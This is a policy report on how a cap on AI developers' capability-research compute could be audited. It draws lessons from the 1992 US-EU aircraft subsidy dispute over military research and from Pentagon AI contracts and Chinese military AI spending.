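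A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces capability compute by a factor of 4.4. If that compute had been growing fivefold a year, roughly the pace of Anthropic's recent spending on research and internal use, the cut would return it to its level about 11 months earlier. If it had been growing threefold a year, the cut would set it back about 16 months. This calculation uses spending as a measure of compute and ignores better algorithms, so it shows only that a delay of about a year is plausible.

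It also shows that the effect is a one-time setback. Once a company has cut its share to 15%, its capability compute can grow as fast as its total compute. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* instead proposes a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for internal R&D. A fixed total would not rise when a company bought more chips, so it would be closer to a spending cap. But a government would have to choose the number and keep revising it. The government could instead apply a 15% share to every company without knowing how many chips each one owned, though an auditor would still need to know.

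The AI Futures Project points out another weakness of any constant share, which is that most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. The group thinks that time would be more valuable later, when moving quickly would be riskier and more capable AI systems could help with safety research.

A common objection is that a US cap would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn a lot from US models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow US developers so closely. It concludes that limits on compute would use up part of the US lead but probably not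 all of it.

ChinaTalk argues that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less capability. That makes a cap less risky for the US but also less effective at slowing progress.

### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a powerful reason to get around it. They worry most about capability research being misclassified and compute being left out of the company's report. They note that neither requires a deliberate lie, since staff who want a low figure may resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could hide work from the executives.

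They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. Their summary of these measures does not specify what the 6% is a share of, and under a 15% cap the size of the error depends heavily on that.

| If the error is 6% of | Highest true share when a company reports 15% | Highest reported share that guarantees a true 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The company's total compute | 21% | 9% |
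| The capability compute it reports | 15.9% | 14.2% |

The first reading seems more natural, because the disclosure divides up a company's total compute. Under it, a company could do 40% more capability research than the cap allows. If the report omitted all the missing compute, the true share would be slightly lower, at 19.8% (21 parts out of 106), because the company's total would also be larger than reported. For comparison, Red Bull's overspend in 2021 was 1.6% of Formula One's cap.

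With an error of that size, auditors could not have verified compliance with the August proposal, which left only 5% of compute for capability research. A company that appeared to comply could have been using 11%, more than twice its allowance. Any strict cap has this problem because the error does not shrink with the allowance.

Most of the slowdown would remain, though. A company that started at 66% and was secretly at 21% would still have cut its capability compute by more than two-thirds. At fivefold annual growth, that would set its capability compute back about eight and a half months, compared with 11 months at 15%. Even with this error, auditors could easily distinguish a company that had slowed down from one that had not. But an honest company at 15% could not be sure that its rival was not at 21%, and that doubt would tempt each company to exceed the cap.

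### Safety research that also improves capabilities

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capability research, because most projects would probably mix the two and the company would know much more about them than the regulator. Its August proposal would have a company publish, by default, all the code and results from the compute that counts toward its safety minimum. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost while its competitors got the results free. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

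Requiring researchers to publish everything could make their results less useful, because they often need to study the company's real systems and the company might keep its latest code and methods out of their experiments. The post therefore allows exceptions approved in advance, for example for code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would try to make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and rise toward 25% once the system was working.

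Publishing a finding removes the company's private advantage, but the finding could still speed up the field, including developers outside the cap. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on them, which raises the effective capability share from 5% to 10%. This treats safety compute as one-fifth as useful for capabilities. If it were half as useful, the effective share would be 17.5%, which is higher than the November cap.

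The November method counts mixed projects against the cap. This is stricter, but it makes them compete with ordinary capability research for the same 15%. A company would have little reason to choose a project that was good for safety and slightly useful for capabilities over one that was very useful for capabilities. The August post also describes a compromise in which auditors would approve private safety research and estimate how much the company's main models could gain from it. The government would then adjust the safety minimum to allow for this gain. That would protect useful mixed projects but bring back the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

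### Waiting for a threshold, or limiting models instead

The Institute for Progress, by contrast, would not restrict companies' resources until automated research crossed a risk threshold. It thinks near-term policies should have benefits even if the feared risks never appear, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A 15% cap from January 2027 would do poorly on the first criterion, because it would burden companies whether or not automated research turned out to be dangerous. Regular disclosures would do better, since investors and officials could use them either way.

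IFP says that AI might still improve much faster under its version of pacing than it does today. It wants to prevent extreme acceleration, while the AI Futures Project wants to slow development as soon as possible. Which approach is better depends largely on how much warning there would be. If automation raised risks gradually and officials could measure them, waiting would avoid slowing development unnecessarily. The AI Futures Project worries that developers might already have passed more dangerous thresholds by the time people agreed that this one had been reached.

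The two groups agree more on how to prepare. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop verification technology with industry, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. Lifland argues that even a conditional policy needs such tools in advance, because the government must be able to enforce limits once a company fails the condition.

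The safety researcher Evan Hubinger, whose ideas inspired the August minimum for published safety research, has argued for limiting which models a company can use internally rather than moving its compute. Lifland and Dean replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), where they rate compute caps as similarly good or slightly better and would ideally combine the two. A cap works immediately, while a delay on using new models has more effect if AI systems start to improve quickly. A delay would not make the audit much simpler, because the auditor would still have to decide when a model was helping with AI research and check that no unreported chips were running newer models.

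OpenAI has suggested measuring results instead. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, it published figures for how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed this as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. An auditor could test it without classifying millions of jobs. But it captures only part of what a model can do, since later training may make a model much better at practical tasks without improving how well it predicts ordinary text. An auditor would also see progress only after a company had made it.

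### Antitrust law and the power to impose a cap

Developers could not agree among themselves to adopt a 15% cap without antitrust risk. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a US law firm, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow development as competitors restricting their output. If the court decided that this was the agreement's only purpose, it would treat the agreement as illegal per se, that is, without weighing its benefits, so a safety motive would be unlikely to change the ruling.

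A court might instead apply the rule of reason, under which it compares the benefits for competition with the harm. Holland & Knight think the form of the agreement would matter a great deal. Companies would be in a better position if they invested jointly in safety research and each decided its own development schedule. Even under the rule of reason, safety is a difficult defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

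Existing antitrust exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, such as mediation or antitrust waivers.

Disclosure carries less antitrust risk because a company that decides by itself to publish its compute allocation, or to limit its own capability research, has not made an agreement with anyone. Larsen and Dean hope that verified figures would start a "race to the top", in which companies slow down because they can see that others have done so. If the companies discussed in advance how each would respond to the others' figures, a court might still find that they had made an agreement.

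A legal cap would not depend on an agreement between competitors, but the government would need the authority to impose it. The August post claimed that the US government could require pacing almost immediately. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or limits on capabilities, and that passing a new one would take too long. The post acknowledges that some of its options may need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may need a new law.

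## The 1992 aircraft agreement and the dispute over Boeing's military research

Even with complete records, a regulator has to decide how to count work that serves two purposes. The United States and the European Community (now the European Union, or EU) faced this problem with dual-use research, which has both civilian and military uses. In 1992 they agreed to limit how much their makers of large passenger jets could gain each year from government-funded research, including military research. When they exchanged figures for the first year, European officials said the American gain was well above the limit, while American officials said it was zero. The dispute later moved to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where 15 years of litigation did not settle the main question about military research.

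### What the agreement limited

Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of European aircraft makers, and their governments lent it much of the money to develop its jets. The US government and Airbus's American rivals, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, objected to this support. European officials replied that the American companies also got help, through research contracts with NASA and the Defense Department. *International Trade* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the studies each side commissioned of the other's support. The American study estimated net support committed to Airbus at $13.1 billion, and the European study estimated indirect support for US makers between 1976 and 1990 at $18 billion to $22 billion. In 1993, after the two sides had signed a limit on indirect support, the US International Trade Commission concluded that nobody could measure such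 support accurately until they agreed on definitions.

The agreement, signed on 17 July 1992, has separate rules for direct and indirect support. It bans new direct support for producing aircraft. It also limits direct support for developing a new aircraft to 33% of the development cost, and the maker has to repay that support with interest. This limit is fairly easy to check because a loan for a named aircraft has a contract and an amount.

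Indirect support is harder to check. *European Union Agreement On Trade In Large Civil Aircraft*, a US Commerce Department page by Enforcement and Compliance, defines it as government money for aeronautical work, including "development of military aircraft", that provides an identifiable benefit to specific large civil aircraft programmes. Each side's benefits in any one year, minus repayments by the makers, may not exceed 3% of the commercial turnover of its large civil aircraft industry, or 4% of any one firm's. GAO calculated that the 3% limit for 1992 was about $700 million for the US and $180 million for Europe.

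An Airbus spokesman said that neither percentage came from an independent analysis. An EU official told GAO that 3% of turnover roughly matched NASA's 1991 budget, presumably meaning its aeronautics budget, since NASA as a whole spent far more.

Government-funded aeronautical research counted as a benefit when it led to an "identifiable reduction in costs" of large civil aircraft. Research done before the agreement did not count, nor did results that a government had made available to the makers on both sides without discrimination, although a company that did the research itself or saw the results early might still have benefited. The two sides would normally calculate the benefit as what the company saved on research and on production equipment or methods. The agreement gave no method for working out what a company would have spent without the government's help.

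Each side had to report every year on:

- the turnover of its industry and of each maker;
- government-funded aeronautical research, with the subject and amount of funding for each project in which a maker took part;
- the identifiable benefits for each civil aircraft programme, for each firm and for the industry.

Officials from the two sides would meet at least twice a year, but each government calculated its own benefits and no outside auditor checked the figures. A government could also withhold any information it considered contrary to its essential security interests to disclose, a large exception for an agreement that covered military research. Aircraft makers often did both civil and military work, and the governments promised only to "encourage" them to publish separate results for each.

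### Two counts of American research

The EU presented its first count in March 1993, adding up government budgets for research relevant to large aircraft. For the US, these were two NASA research budgets and the Defense Department's funding for the national aerospace plane, an experimental craft meant to fly into orbit. The EU calculated that American makers had received benefits worth 4.4% to 5.8% of turnover in 1992. It said this was too low, because it had not been able to assess the Defense Department's full aeronautics budget. It put the benefits to its own industry at 1.02% to 1.32% of turnover, depending on whether turnover included engine makers and other aeronautics companies or only the Airbus partners.

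The US replied in July. The Commerce Department had worked out a method with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas and asked each to identify any savings on its civil aircraft from government research that was not publicly available. Both reported none. The US said it had expected this, because only research done since July 1992 counted and such research usually takes years to produce anything a company can sell.

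| | EU method | US method |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Research budgets | Savings on civil aircraft |
| Source of the figures | Government budgets | The aircraft makers |
| Research that leads nowhere | Counts in full | Counts as zero |
| Research for aircraft not yet announced | Counts in full | Left out at first |
| First period covered | Calendar year 1992 | July 1992 to June 1993 |
| Result for the US | 4.4% to 5.8% of turnover | Zero |

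The US method was closer to the wording of the agreement, which limited benefits to specific aircraft rather than research budgets. But it relied on estimates from the companies that had the most to gain from a low figure. As the EU pointed out, it also gave no value to failed research, though a company can save money by learning what does not work. American negotiators answered that the companies would probably not have paid for such research themselves. The EU's figures were easier to check because anyone could look up a budget, but they measured government spending rather than the makers' gains.

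Counting the benefits to future aircraft was also difficult. If research for a new jet counted only after a company announced the jet, years of benefits could fall in a single year and exceed the limit. One American manufacturer suggested counting a research contract early if the chance of an eventual benefit was above some figure, perhaps 10%. A US trade official noted that a company could then exceed the limit because of an aircraft it never built. In its second report, in September 1994, the US again found no benefit to existing aircraft, but it added a value for possible future ones, which was well within the limit.

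The loose wording was partly deliberate. A Commerce Department official told GAO that one aim of the negotiators "was to be vague" about indirect support. Some European companies also liked the vagueness because they hoped to receive more indirect support.

### How the agreement ended

The two sides still disagreed widely in 2004. In a memo on the agreement, the European Commission (2004) put indirect support for the American industry in the 2003 financial year at up to $2.74 billion, or 11.9% of turnover. About $2 billion of this came from the Defense Department and more than $600 million from NASA. At that turnover, the limit would have been about $690 million. NASA's money alone would have been close to the limit, so the claim of a large breach depended on how much of the military research counted as indirect support.

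The Commission argued that most government spending on research for an aeronautical product reduced research costs for Boeing, the main potential user of that research, even if the research failed. The Commission's memo was advocacy, published on the day the agreement broke down. It put a nearly identical sum for 2002 at only 8.6%, which shows how much the percentage depended on turnover.

On 6 October 2004, the US sent the EU a diplomatic note terminating the agreement and began a WTO complaint about support for Airbus. The EU argued that the termination was invalid because the agreement required a year's notice or evidence that the EU had violated it. The US disagreed. *Article 21.5 DSU Appellate Body Report United States—Measures Affecting Trade* (Hillman and Reynolds, 2020) says the US hoped to limit government financing for the A350, a new Airbus jet, so the dispute over military research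 was probably not the immediate cause of the termination. But FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, blames the agreement's failure on its imprecise definition of indirect support and its lack of enforcement provisions.

### What the WTO decided

The EU's case against the US, known as DS353, began on 27 June 2005, according to the British government's *Trade dispute DS353* (2022). It covered eight NASA research programmes, 23 Defense Department programmes and tax breaks, according to the Third World Network. The WTO's subsidy rules had no 3% allowance. The EU had to show that the US government had made a financial contribution to Boeing, that Boeing had benefited from it, and that this had harmed Airbus.

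A WTO panel report issued in March 2011 found $5.3 billion of subsidies to Boeing between 1989 and 2006, according to Mondaq (2011). That figure covers every kind of subsidy in the case, including tax breaks, not just research support. The Commission had claimed about $23 billion for the shorter period from 1992 to 2004.

To separate military work from work useful to civil aircraft, the panel asked whether each type of contract was mainly for the benefit of Boeing or of the government. It looked at the stated purpose and at who could use the results. Boeing kept the patents under all the contracts, while the government could use the inventions free of charge for its own purposes. The Defense Department had unlimited rights to research data under its ordinary purchasing contracts, but Boeing could keep the data to itself for a time under "assistance instruments", through which the two shared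 the cost of research.

| Type of contract | Panel, 2011 | Appellate Body, 2012 | Appellate Body, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA research contracts | Subsidy | Subsidy | Not the main dispute |
| Defense Department assistance instruments | Subsidy | Subsidy | Not the main dispute |
| Defense Department procurement contracts | Purchase of a service, so not a subsidy | No decision | No decision |

The Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, rejected the panel's test. It found that the NASA contracts and assistance instruments, which it compared to joint ventures in which the government had invested, were subsidies that had harmed Airbus. But it did not decide whether the procurement contracts were subsidies, because the panel had stopped its analysis after classing them as purchases of services and had made too few findings.

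The US then changed the NASA contracts and assistance instruments to give the government a free licence to use Boeing's inventions commercially. The EU argued that the government, which does not build passenger jets, would never use such a licence. The US answered that Boeing now risked competition from a future government. A second panel ruled that the change did not withdraw the subsidy.

The EU also challenged the procurement contracts again. In the *Appellee Submission of the United States* (2017), the US trade office, USTR, argued that the contracts served only military needs. It said that export controls kept Boeing from using military technology in civil aircraft, and that fewer than one contract in 100 led to a patentable invention with a possible civil use. The EU cited patents that came from military research and explicitly discussed commercial aircraft, along with three examples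 of civil use.

The second panel sided with the US. It gave weight to the contracts' military purpose and found too little evidence that the research had meaningful civil uses. In March 2019, the Appellate Body ruled that the panel should have paid more attention to what the research had produced, but again lacked the evidence to decide whether the contracts were subsidies.

Patent records suggest that Boeing used military ideas in its civil work. Hillman and Reynolds cite data on its patent applications from 2002 to 2011, which contained 172 citations of patents with military or mixed uses. Of these, 128 were in applications for civilian patents. A citation shows that an idea was relevant to a later invention, but not how much money it saved. Patents also leave out much of what engineers learn, such as better ways to manufacture a part.

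The second round alone took almost six and a half years, although WTO rules call for such reviews to finish within 90 days where possible. In 2020 the EU won the right to impose $4.0 billion a year in trade countermeasures. That sum does not measure research support, and the WTO never decided how much of the Defense Department's procurement spending, if any, had subsidised civil aircraft.

### Three ways to count a $100 million project

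The EU at first counted whole budgets for dual-use research, while the US counted only the costs that makers were spared. A 1979 agreement points to a method between the two, which is to count a share of the research costs. Under its pricing rule, reprinted in the WTO's *Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft* (2021), the price of a civil aircraft should reflect the "pro-rated costs of military research and development" later applied to it.

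Suppose the Defense Department pays an aircraft maker $100 million to develop a wing for a military transport plane. The engineers spend 30% of their hours on a new method of making wing panels, and the company later uses that method for a passenger jet. Without the contract, the company would have spent $12 million of its own money to develop a method good enough for the jet. The last column shows the total for 25 such projects in one year. All the figures are invented.

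| Method | Civil figure for one project | Total for 25 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole project | $100 million | $2.5 billion |
| Count a share, by engineers' hours | $30 million | $750 million |
| Count the cost the company was spared | $12 million | $300 million |

The American limit for 1992 was about $700 million. The first method would show a huge breach of that limit, the second a small one and the third none. All three methods use the same accurate records, so better records would not settle the matter.

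The civil share also depends on how the accountants allocate the panel work. Dividing the project by hours treats that work as entirely civil, although the military plane uses the panels too. If the accountants split it equally between the two aircraft, the civil share would fall to $15 million per project, or $375 million for 25 projects, well within the limit.

Counting the spared cost requires guessing what the company would have done without the contract. If the research was so risky that the company would never have paid for it, the spared cost is zero, even if the research made the jet much better. Hillman and Reynolds note that governments may fund research precisely because no private firm would take the risk, which leaves no obvious market price for comparison.

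### Agreeing on the rule before reporting starts

A cap on AI research would need a rule for shared work before developers filed their first reports, because once the figures are known, each side can see which method favours it. The rule would have to specify the method, the basis for any shares, the period, the treatment of failed work and future products, and who makes the estimates. The US and the EU disagreed on nearly all of these points in 1993.

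Counting only the cost a developer was spared would work badly for a cap on AI research. The aircraft agreement was meant to limit an unfair commercial advantage, so it made sense to measure what a company had gained. A cap meant to slow research has to limit the work itself, whoever pays for it. Counting whole projects, as Formula One generally does when a team cannot separate its racing costs, would be easier to check. But military AI work ordered by a government would then use up part of the developer's allowance, and the government might press for an exemption. Counting only a share of each project would avoid some of that conflict if the developer kept reliable records of staff time and compute.

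The rule would also have to specify whether a project is categorized by its purpose or its later use. An auditor can read the purpose in the contract when the work begins, but civil uses may appear only years later. An annual cap could classify projects by purpose at first and rely on a clawback like Formula One's to account for later uses.

Vague wording helped the US and the EU reach an agreement, so a more precise rule can be harder to agree on. Negotiators of an AI spending limit could test a proposed rule on a few past projects before signing, with each side calculating the figures separately. If the results were far apart, they would know that they had not yet agreed on what to limit.

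## Military AI work inside commercial developers

An AI developer can train one general model and sell it to both the public and the armed forces, sometimes after adapting a copy for military use. The general training serves both, so a cap on capability research would need one rule for counting it and another for counting the military work that follows. The US government already has detailed rules for dividing research costs between itself and its contractors, but they mostly don't cover the type of contract used in its best-known agreements with AI developers.

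### The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers

In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The agreements covered "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The department's digital and AI office, the CDAO, called its strategy a "commercial-first approach". Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted that the money would go to widely available commercial technology rather than research designed for the military, and that the four agreements would total $800 million only if the office used all its options.

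The developers also adapt their models for military customers. Anthropic said it would build prototypes fine-tuned on Defense Department data, and it already sold Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. OpenAI offers custom national security models "on a limited basis" alongside its general ones. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Meeting that request would change a general model's behavior more than its knowledge.

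These agreements are small compared with the developers' own research. A $200 million ceiling over two years is $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of what Anthropic was spending on R&D in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's agreement broke down in February 2026, after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that its Pentagon contracts had apparently been cancelled. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon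 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. On 18 November, the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The appeals court's reasoning also shows how much a military model depends on its developer. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

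Other developers expanded their military work. OpenAI agreed in February to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). In May, the Pentagon announced similar deals with companies including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) counted eight companies and reported that some had not yet signed formal contracts. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay. By the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

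### How US rules divide research costs

The Defense Department sorts its research budget into eight categories. The first three are basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. The next two cover the development of prototypes and complete systems. The others cover management, upgrades to systems already in use, and a pilot scheme for software. These categories describe how close the work is to use in the field, so AI can appear in any of them.

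A separate rule covers research that a contractor does on its own initiative. Section 31.205-18 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US rulebook for government purchases, calls this "independent research and development". It includes basic research, applied research, development and concept studies, as long as no grant sponsors the work and no contract requires it. The contractor can add a reasonable share of the cost to the overhead it charges on government contracts that reimburse its expenses. If a company spent $1 billion on such research and charged 10% of its overhead to those contracts, the government would pay about $100 million.

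Whether research counts as a company's own or as contract research depends on the wording of the contract. In *ATK Thiokol v. United States* (2010), the company had developed a rocket motor for a Japanese customer. The government argued that the customer's contract implicitly required the development work, so none of the cost belonged in the overhead on US contracts. A federal appeals court ruled for the company because the contract did not specifically require that work. If a spending cap treated the two kinds of research differently, a developer and its customer could change how a project counted by rewriting one clause.

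The Defense Contract Audit Agency checks whether the costs charged to government contracts are reasonable, permitted and assigned to the right contracts. Contractors with enough of this business must also follow the government's Cost Accounting Standards, which require them to divide shared costs consistently. If AI developers worked under these rules, their auditors would have to determine how much of a shared computing bill belonged to each customer. Verification of a spending cap could start from this tested approach, although the rules are designed to catch overstated costs rather than understated ones.

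### Agreements that fall outside those rules

The 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are "other transaction agreements", a type of contract that Congress created partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government work. The FAR, including its rule on contractors' own research, does not govern them. OpenAI's is a "fixed amount" agreement to build prototypes, according to *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The notices for Anthropic's and Google's agreements, reprinted in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), use the same terms. The government pays an agreed sum under such an agreement instead of reimbursing costs, so it has less reason to ask what the work actually cost.

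Procurement records list both the OpenAI and the Anthropic agreements as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* and *HQ08832590014*. They also record significant participation by a "non-traditional" contractor. US law generally reserves that label for companies that have done no defence work under the full accounting standards in the past year. A company can therefore qualify because it doesn't keep the kind of accounts needed to verify a spending cap.

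US law still generally lets GAO, the audit office of Congress, examine a company's records if a prototype agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments. Companies that have not recently given any government body such access are exempt. Moving the work to an ordinary contract would not necessarily open the company's records to auditors, because standard commercial products sold at fixed prices are also largely exempt from the cost rules.

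The public records of OpenAI's agreement are hard to reconcile.

| Detail | Official notice, June 2025 | Procurement record, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $200 million | Up to $1,999,999 |
| Main place of work | Washington area | Las Vegas |
| Type of work | Prototypes, paid from research funds | A product code for software as a service |
| End date | July 2026 | June 2027 |

The notice gives the ceiling, while the procurement record gives the sum the government had committed, about 1% of that ceiling. Both figures can be accurate, but using the ceiling to measure military AI research would overstate the committed money about a hundredfold. The record also doesn't show how much general training went into the prototypes.

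Even these records are becoming harder to find. Poulson reports that other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending, and that the government has begun phasing out anonymous access to the older database that did publish them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the news outlet The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

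The notices name OpenAI Public Sector LLC and Google Public Sector LLC as the contractors, while Anthropic signed under its own name. A cap would therefore have to cover each developer's whole corporate group, as Formula One's does.

### Why budget labels do not isolate AI research

The Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for a programme it calls the "AI Arsenal" in the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). That is about 1.5 times OpenAI's entire R&D expense in 2025. The money would pay for secure data centres, supercomputers and AI chips owned by the government. The proposal also includes an investment fund for energy, factories, communications and logistics. A chip bought with this money could train a new model, but it could also run an existing one or simulate the weather.

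The Pentagon requested about $55 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, about 244 times the roughly $225 million of a year earlier. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* describes this as a broad category that includes buying equipment, research, training and maintenance, so the increase does not show that AI research grew at a similar rate. Congress may also change the amounts. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four responsible committees had finished their versions by August.

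AI is often one component of a larger programme. A drone's budget line, for example, covers its engine and airframe as well as the software that recognises targets. In a 2022 report on the Defense Department's AI strategies and inventory, GAO found that officials had begun a process for listing AI activities but had no overall plan for making the list complete and accurate. The first inventory counted 685 projects as of April 2021 and left out classified ones. A count of projects also doesn't show total AI spending, because the department would still have to decide how much of each programme's cost was for AI.

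Published budget tables combine many secret programmes into single lines labelled "classified programs". Outsiders can see each line's total but can't tell whether the money pays for an AI model or a satellite.

Some military AI work is outside the Defense Department's budget. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, belongs to the Energy Department. Anthropic says the laboratory planned to offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff, and that this would help with research in nuclear deterrence and other fields. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* confirms that Congress funds nuclear weapons programmes through a different bill.

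### Military-civil fusion in China

China's national strategy of military-civil fusion aims to let the armed forces and the civilian economy share technology, laboratories and skilled people. President Xi Jinping made it a national priority in the mid-2010s. The government has encouraged private companies to bid for military work and has set up funds and research centres that serve both sides. Companies differ in how much they take part, so the strategy is not proof that every Chinese AI company works for the military. Officials have also struggled to overcome secrecy and the power of established state suppliers. But a contract with the armed forces is only one of several ways public money can reach research with military uses.

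In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Acharya and Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure China's public spending on AI research from outside. For civilian spending, they used Chinese budget documents and information on state research programmes to estimate how much of each programme went to AI. They had much less information about military spending, so they relied on estimates of total defence research and assumptions about AI's share of it.

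| Public spending on AI R&D in China, 2018 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Military | $0.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Total | $2.0 billion | $8.4 billion |

The high estimate for the military is nine times the low one. Acharya and Arnold called their findings provisional and had only low to moderate confidence in the total. Local government spending and state investment funds were especially hard to measure. Acharya and Arnold were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year, as some commentators had claimed. The estimate was useful for correcting such claims, but it could not have shown whether China was complying with a $1 billion cap on military AI research.

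These figures predate ChatGPT and the large Chinese language models, and later studies measure different things. In 2021, another CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, used purchasing records to estimate that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems, but this covers purchases rather than research. In 2025, CSET examined more than 2,800 Chinese military contract notices related to AI from 2023 and 2024, and found many suppliers outside the traditional state-owned defence industry. The same year, Bank of America estimated that the Chinese government might provide about $56 billion of the country's 2025 AI investment, mainly for data centres, chips and other infrastructure. Subtracting one of these figures from another would not show what China spends on military AI research.

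### Three rules applied to two projects

A cap could cover work based on its purpose, who pays for it, or the capability it produces. If the rule were based on purpose, only civilian work would count. If it were based on funding, only work that the developer pays for would count. If it were based on capability, any work that made a model more capable would count, regardless of who wanted it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends $2 billion training a general model. The Defense Department has paid $200 million towards the training in advance, and the developer expects 5% of the model's revenue to come from the armed forces. The developer then spends another $50 million, all from the department, on fine-tuning a copy with classified intelligence reports.

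| Rule | Amount counted for the shared training | Amount counted for the classified fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | $2 billion, or $1.9 billion if the developer can deduct the military's share | Nothing |
| Who pays | $1.8 billion | Nothing |
| Capability produced | $2 billion | Nothing if the copy improves only at its own task, $50 million if it becomes more capable in general |

An auditor can judge the purpose of AI work most easily when the customer has written it down. *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, part of an older study of weapons research, argues that military research is an organised process in which officials ask for particular capabilities and direct money towards them. Such a process leaves documents that an auditor could read. But the same study cites the physicist Kosta Tsipis, who observed that weapons often combine technologies that developed separately.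 The modern cruise missile, for example, grew out of smaller electronics and an efficient small jet engine. A general-purpose AI model is this kind of component, and when the developer trains it, nobody may know which military systems will use it.

Results also move from military to civilian work. The study notes that after the US cancelled Dyna-Soar, a planned military spaceplane, its technology more or less reappeared in NASA's space shuttle. Anthropic's agreement provided for exchanging technical insights, performance data and feedback from military use. If these helped to improve the general Claude models, military money would have advanced Anthropic's civilian research without using up any of its allowance.

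**Who pays** is the easiest test to check, because a payment leaves records at both the developer and the customer, but it is also easy to manipulate. If the Defense Department bought $200 million of subscriptions after the model was finished, the developer would have paid for all the training and the full $2 billion would count. If the department paid the same sum in advance and called it research support, only $1.8 billion would count, for identical work. Under a contract that reimburses costs, the government might also pay, through overhead, for some of the developer's own research without ordering it. Under a fixed-amount agreement, if the classified project cost $65 million instead of $50 million, the developer would pay the extra $15 million, which would count.

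This rule would be harder to apply in China, where a state investment fund might buy shares in a developer without choosing any of its projects. If the money counted as a government payment, much of the developer's research could fall outside the cap. If it counted as the developer's own money, a government could use share purchases to pay for work it had ordered.

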